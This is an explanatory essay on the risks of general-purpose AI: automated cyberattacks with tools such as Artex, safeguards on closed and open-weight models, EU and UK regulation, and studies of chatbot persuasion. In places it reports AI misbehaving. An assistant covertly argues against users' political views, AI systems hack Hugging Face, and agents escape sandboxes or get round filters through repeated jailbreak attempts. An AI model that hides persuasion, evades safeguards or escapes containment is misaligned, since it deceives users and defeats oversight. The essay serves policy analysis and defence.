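Ready-made software has since made such attacks easier to start. Artex is a free program that directs a language model through the stages of an intrusion. Its stated purpose is penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own network and report the weaknesses. The FBI said in a November 2026 alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a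 target to gaining privileged access. In South Korea, attackers used Artex to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Its officials attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to Artex-like programs combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But they found that none of the exploited weaknesses was new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The programs are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

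The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and says that campaigns since at least October have targeted critical infrastructure around the world. (The term "Super Intelligence" follows Trump's order on terminology; the attackers used ordinary AI.) ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the bureau named no victims and gave no count of incidents. Earlier that week, the US government's cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

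The NCSC's finding that the methods are old is less reassuring about most organisations than about those that take security seriously. Many known weaknesses survived because nobody skilled had looked for them, and an agent can search all night for a forgotten password or an unprotected server at little cost. An attacker with few skills does not need a new method if the old ones still work on thousands of hospitals, schools and town councils.

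These attacks still fall far short of mass harm. Most known cases involve stolen data, which can hurt people badly but doesn't kill thousands. To do that, an attacker would probably have to disable a power grid or water system and keep it from recovering, which takes knowledge of the particular plant as well as its computers. Small groups are also not the main attackers of such systems. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* attributes the figure in its title to the head of the NCSC.

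### Finding flaws and repairing them

An AI system that can help thieves find flaws in software can also help its makers find and repair them. Makers have the advantage of seeing the source code, which they can search before they release the product. On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

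A software fix protects only the computers it is installed on. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows, but many organisations did not install it or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it automatically. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt hospitals across England, which cancelled thousands of appointments.

Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old software with the new to see what changed. If a gang takes 20 days to turn a fix into a working attack, and a hospital installs updates after 30 days, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the gang's work to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. It would have to install updates within 11 days to reduce its exposure to 10 days again. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours.

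Installing updates faster is risky because an update can break the equipment that depends on it. A hospital has to test the update, find a time when doctors can do without the system, and persuade somebody to take responsibility, while an attacker whose program crashes can simply try again. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, thinks this kind of imbalance will favour attackers for now.

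AI companies are more hopeful about defence. According to Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter on AI and cybersecurity in August 2026. In the text, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories expected attacks using AI to become far more widespread within months, and saw "a limited window" in which defenders could use the same technology to repair weaknesses that had built up over years.

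Some AI companies sell both the models that make cyberattacks easier and the tools that defend against them, so they gain from both urgency and optimism. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a plan for giving defenders more access to AI, acknowledges that the same abilities lower the barriers for attackers. After the company's AI systems hacked Hugging Face in July, its president, Greg Brockman, was franker in *The Defender's Window*, where he admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its own models.

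The letter was right about the direction of events. In September, experts had seen software makers release fixes at record rates but no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting such a rise. It's still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the long run. If AI removes flaws from important software before release, attackers will have fewer to find. But AI also helps people write a great deal of new software, and much old equipment will never receive another update.

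Defending against a biological attack is slower than defending against a cyberattack. A company can send a software fix around the world in minutes, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. But a biological attacker has to buy materials and equipment from suppliers. Some companies that make DNA to order already screen customers and their orders, and governments can require the rest to do so. Screening makes it harder to obtain materials, a physical step that advice from AI cannot remove.

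### Why open-weight models make control harder

A company that keeps its model's weights private can limit misuse by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests, closing accounts and adding safeguards later. For example, in 2026 Anthropic banned a Chinese-speaking group that had used teams of agents against about 50 organisations.

These controls don't block every forbidden request. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In practice the attempts are not independent, and repeated failures may lead the company to close the account. Still, the attackers in Mexico did all their damage with closed models.

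With an open-weight model, nobody monitors the requests, there is no account to close, and users can remove the safeguards. Artex, a program rather than a model, shows how hard it is to withdraw something once it is public. Its developer removed the code in October 2026. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet up to late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but the withdrawal did not stop the program from spreading.

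A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning to hack by removing material about cyberattacks from its training text, but this may achieve little. Suppose one model scores 30% on a hacking test and its successor would score 90%, but removing the material lowers that to 80%. The removal has prevented only a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

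Leaving more hacking knowledge out of a model would be hard, because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill used to exploit other people's mistakes, and a developer cannot remove that skill without ruining the model for its customers. Dangerous biology depends more on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained small language models on text from which they had filtered such facts. The models' other abilities did not suffer, and the models still lacked most of this knowledge even after substantial retraining on the filtered-out material. They could still use the facts if somebody put them in the prompt, so filtering would do less to stop an attacker who already had the right papers.

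Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers to examine confidential code, without sending anything to a foreign company or waiting for approval. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will sometimes block legitimate defensive work. Keeping the best models closed would not remove the present danger. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in April that attackers can do real harm with "capable mid-tier systems" (Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026)).

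For the strongest abilities, though, open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time. In an earlier assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced cyber operations in the near term. It now thinks open-weight models will probably match the Zero Energy results during 2027. If the lag is four to six months, a hospital that installs updates once a month gets four to six rounds of fixes before anyone can download a model that good. Old machines on its network whose makers no longer issue updates get no fixes, so the NCSC wants organisations to take such systems off the internet now.

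## How the risks of general-purpose systems differ from those of chatbots and narrow tools

When thieves use an AI agent to steal a hospital's records, the patients who suffer have never used the agent and may not know it exists. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot, by contrast, chose to ask it a question. Narrow tools, such as software that reads X-rays, differ from both. The table compares typical cases.

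| | Consumer chatbot | Narrow tool | General-purpose system used as an agent or adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who suffers | Mostly users and people close to them | People in the tool's path, such as patients or civilians near a target | Possibly whole populations, including people who never used it |
| Path to harm | A reply that the user believes or acts on | An error or misuse in one task | Many steps: a break-in, help with a weapon, bad advice in a crisis, an escape |
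| Separate harms or many at once | Mostly separate | Depends on how many places use the same tool | Can strike many at once |
| Adversary | Seldom | In war and crime, but seldom in medicine | Often a state or criminal, possibly the system itself |
| Undoing the damage | The company can change the product, though deaths are final | The owner can withdraw the tool | Hard after a theft of weights, an escape or a war |
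| Who can act | Product maker, courts, consumer regulators | Maker, buyer, the regulator of that field | Model developer and states, for some risks only states together |

The same model can appear in the first and last columns. When it is used as a chatbot, it usually causes harm only if a person decides to act on its answer, which gives someone like a pharmacist or a parent a chance to step in. An agent carries out the steps itself, and the first person to notice may be the victim.

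A risk that many people will be harmed at once is harder to cope with than separate risks to each person, even if the average number of deaths is the same. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying because of a product, there will be one death on average, and the chance of more than five is below one in 1,000. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that the product kills all of them together, the average is still one death, but an insurer or a health service that could cope with the first case would collapse in the second. Chatbots can also fail everywhere at once, as when OpenAI's overly agreeable update reached all of its users. OpenAI could withdraw that update within days because the model ran on the company's own computers.

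A known weakness is much more dangerous when there is an adversary who can exploit it. Once doctors knew how often Epic's sepsis tool failed, they could rely on it less, and the infection did not change in response to the tool's mistakes. But an army that discovered a similar weakness in its enemy's sensors would move its forces to take advantage of it.

The maker of a chatbot can add an age check on its own. The developer of a general-purpose model has to retrain the model or restrict access to it to keep people from using it for hacking. These measures don't affect an equally capable model whose weights are published by a developer abroad, and the government at home can only bargain with that developer's government.

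### Counting chatbot harms and catastrophes

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations about medicine. Inspectors who read a million such conversations will find about 1,000 dangerous answers, and chance will seldom move that count by more than about 60. They can therefore measure the rate precisely enough to see whether an update has halved it. Showing that an answer caused a particular injury is harder, as the lawsuits against OpenAI illustrate.

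Nobody can estimate the yearly risk of a catastrophe precisely from a decade without one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, and the years are independent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)¹⁰. By the usual 95% standard, such a record rules out only values of p that would make it less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), so the record is compatible with a yearly chance as high as about 26%.

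| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual probability compatible with the record |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

It would therefore take about three centuries of quiet to show, from the record alone, that the risk was below 1% a year.

The 26% is an upper limit, not an estimate. A quiet decade is about 18 times as likely if the annual risk is 1% as if it is 26%, so the record favours the lower figure, though it is also compatible with no risk.

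Because AI changes so quickly, assuming that p stays the same makes the record look more reassuring than it should. A quiet decade before 2026 is mostly evidence about models that could not have broken into a well-defended network. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and the same calculation for three months gives a limit above 99.9%, which rules out almost no value of p.

Because crashes are rare, aviation investigators also study near misses. Regulators could study AI agents' escapes from their sandboxes in the same way, but to estimate the risk of a catastrophe they would need to know how often an escape leads to one. Suppose they record 20 escapes in a year. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 2%, and if each has a one-in-100 chance, it is about 18%. Counting escapes would show whether they were becoming more common, but not which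 of those estimates was right. Governments have to judge that from tests of what models can do and arguments about what might happen next, which leave more room for disagreement than counts of chatbots' bad answers.

### Two sets of duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes a distinction much like the one in the table. Under *Article 50*, in the European Commission's official text as amended to July 2026, a company that provides an AI system for talking to people must make sure they know by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission applies this duty to agents and avatars as well as chatbots. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that general-purpose models fall outside the article, so the duty belongs to whoever builds the product.

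A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act's explanatory text, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). A chatbot company can meet its disclosure duty with one line of text, whereas the duties for systemic risk last as long as the model does and mostly protect people who may never use it.

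The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates that figure by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. The Commission can also place a model in the group because of its abilities or impact, regardless of how many operations its training took.

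A 2025 Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that they must always assess under its safety chapter:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber abilities
- harmful manipulation

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models, not the products built on them. But developers must still consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model and the computing power available to run it. This is sensible, since GPT-6 Astra scored far better on ARC-AGI-3 with different software around it.

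The experts who led the chapter's drafting were already worried about the threshold. They had assumed that the duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the European Commission had not committed to a change. The summer's amendments left the threshold unchanged, although the Commission describes it as "currently under review".

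A threshold that is too low wastes the regulator's time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The drafters wanted a safety unit of 100. With 36 staff, the unit could assign three people to each of 12 models, but if it had to watch 300, each person would have more than eight.

The EU AI Act has a third category, "high-risk" systems, which includes many narrow tools, such as software that sorts job applications. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for many of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for others to 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Cooley says the duties for chatbots and general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The amendment also banned AI tools that make fake intimate images of identifiable people. The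 Slovenian regulator AKOS says the new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026.

On 2 August the Commission also gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU's leaders to enforce these rules fully. Its signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they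 want the EU to be able to check those declarations. This seems a more urgent weakness than the threshold, because identifying dangerous models does little good if inspectors have to rely on what the developers say about them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain separated security risks from social harms by changing the remit of a government body. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. A letter to a select committee, published by UK Parliament (2025), explains that the new name reflects its focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and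 biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

The UK government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle maintained that its work would not change, and said in a written statement to Parliament that the new name better described the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". Some outside experts saw the change as a retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who told reporters they were concerned, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

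The British line comes close to the table's row on adversaries. The institute studies what criminals and hostile states might do with AI, and what AI might do if it escaped control, whereas a biased hiring tool can harm thousands of applicants without anyone intending it. The line does not separate rare disasters from everyday harm, since the crimes it covers include fraud, which is very common. Political persuasion is hard to place because it can involve both free speech and a hostile state, but researchers at the institute have continued to study it.

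### What a chatbot filter leaves in place

A chatbot's filter is often a second, smaller model that checks the user's message and the draft reply, and blocks anything that looks harmful. Because the filter is part of the chatbot product, a software company that rents the same underlying model to run an agent may use a different one, and a spy who has stolen the model's weights can run it without any filter.

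Harmful behavior is also harder to filter in agents than in chatbots. A filter that detects talk of suicide won't flag an agent that lists the files on a server. Even a filter designed to detect hacking is hard to make reliable, because the steps look much the same when an engineer is repairing the system. An attack may consist entirely of steps that are harmless on their own.

Developers can watch whole sequences of actions, and they can train the model to refuse harmful requests, which protects every product built on it as long as nobody removes the training. But to learn what a thief could do with a model, testers have to turn the safeguards off, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with its Zero Energy network. A company that reports only how well its chatbot behaves has not shown what a thief could do with the model. Likewise, guarding the weights from spies does not protect a lonely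 teenager who has grown attached to a companion bot.

### Chatbots and political opinion

Harmful manipulation, the last of the Code's four risks, does not fit the table well. It happens in conversation, like other chatbot harms, but one change to a chatbot's instructions could affect millions of voters at once, and a hostile government might be responsible. Some of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that governments would use AI to drive a population to war. Since 2025, several large experiments have measured how well chatbots persuade.

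In one study, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, the main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The shift was more than 10 points on a less familiar question, whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

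*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by almost 12 percentage points. Training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one. The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

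Their results show that the European threshold can miss persuasive models. The researchers took a small open-weight Llama model, which a propagandist could run on a laptop, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made the small model at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Training the small model had taken about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, one-thirteenth of the amount at which the law presumes systemic risk.

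Persuading people to act may be a different skill from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked British adults to sign real petitions, including one on nuclear disarmament. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A foreign power might therefore achieve more by mobilising its existing supporters than by converting its opponents. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to talk to the AI.

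Few people choose to sit through a political argument with a chatbot outside an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in everyday use. They built a general assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary assistant and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. A third group received no persuasion.

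| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. There were few openings for the argument, and 40% of the first group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Those who encountered it more often were no more persuaded. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

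This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, and it is fairly reassuring, but the danger is not negligible. If half of all voters used one company's assistant and it switched one in 100 of them to the same side, a vote tied at 50% each would end at 50.5% to 49.5%. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people's views are firmer. However, they changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a determined government could also retrain the model or bias the sources it searches. Outsiders could discover such a campaign by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers. An agent that spies on a network would be much harder to discover, because only its operator sees what it does.

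### Dangerous narrow tools

Software that can do only one thing may still threaten many people. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used protein-design software to rewrite the sequences of known toxins, without making any of the proteins. The screening programs that DNA companies use to check orders missed many of the rewritten sequences. After developers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to work as toxins.

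Protein-design software cannot hold a conversation or plan an attack, and someone would still have to make the protein. That takes laboratory skill, which novices lacked in Active Site's trial but a trained biologist with bad intentions would already have. European law on general-purpose models would probably not apply to such software, because under the Commission's guidelines a model is general-purpose only if it can generate language. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, also took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

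Targeting systems cause harm with a government's approval. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said it was wrong about 10% of the time and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each name. If both figures are right, the system wrongly marked as many as 3,700 people. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems only helped analysts compare information. As the officers described it, Lavender did little more than give each person a score. The scale of the harm would have come from how many people it scored and how readily officers accepted the results.

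Even a narrow tool could upset the nuclear balance. A program that only detects the sound of submarines in ocean noise could, if it worked well enough, deprive a country of its second-strike capability. The Soviet warning system that raised the false alarm in 1983 was far simpler than any chatbot, but it was dangerous because it was connected to a nuclear arsenal.

The strategic threat a system poses depends more on how well it performs dangerous tasks, and on what its owner has connected it to, than on how many tasks it can attempt. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022 could discuss almost any subject, yet it threatened no country's deterrent. A small general-purpose model that runs on a phone today can summarise letters and plan a holiday, but it would be of little use for attacking a hardened network.

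Generality makes a threat harder to contain. A government can restrict a protein-design program without affecting the rest of the economy, whereas restricting a general-purpose model that can hack would also affect the bank that uses it to write software. General-purpose models can also operate narrow tools. An agent could run a protein-design program for someone who had never learned to use it, though someone would still have to do the laboratory work. Pruet and colleagues add that general systems are increasingly taking over specialised functions, so an army that buys a targeting program in a few years' time may be buying a general-purpose model with a targeting interface. The AI Act would not apply to either kind of targeting system, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.
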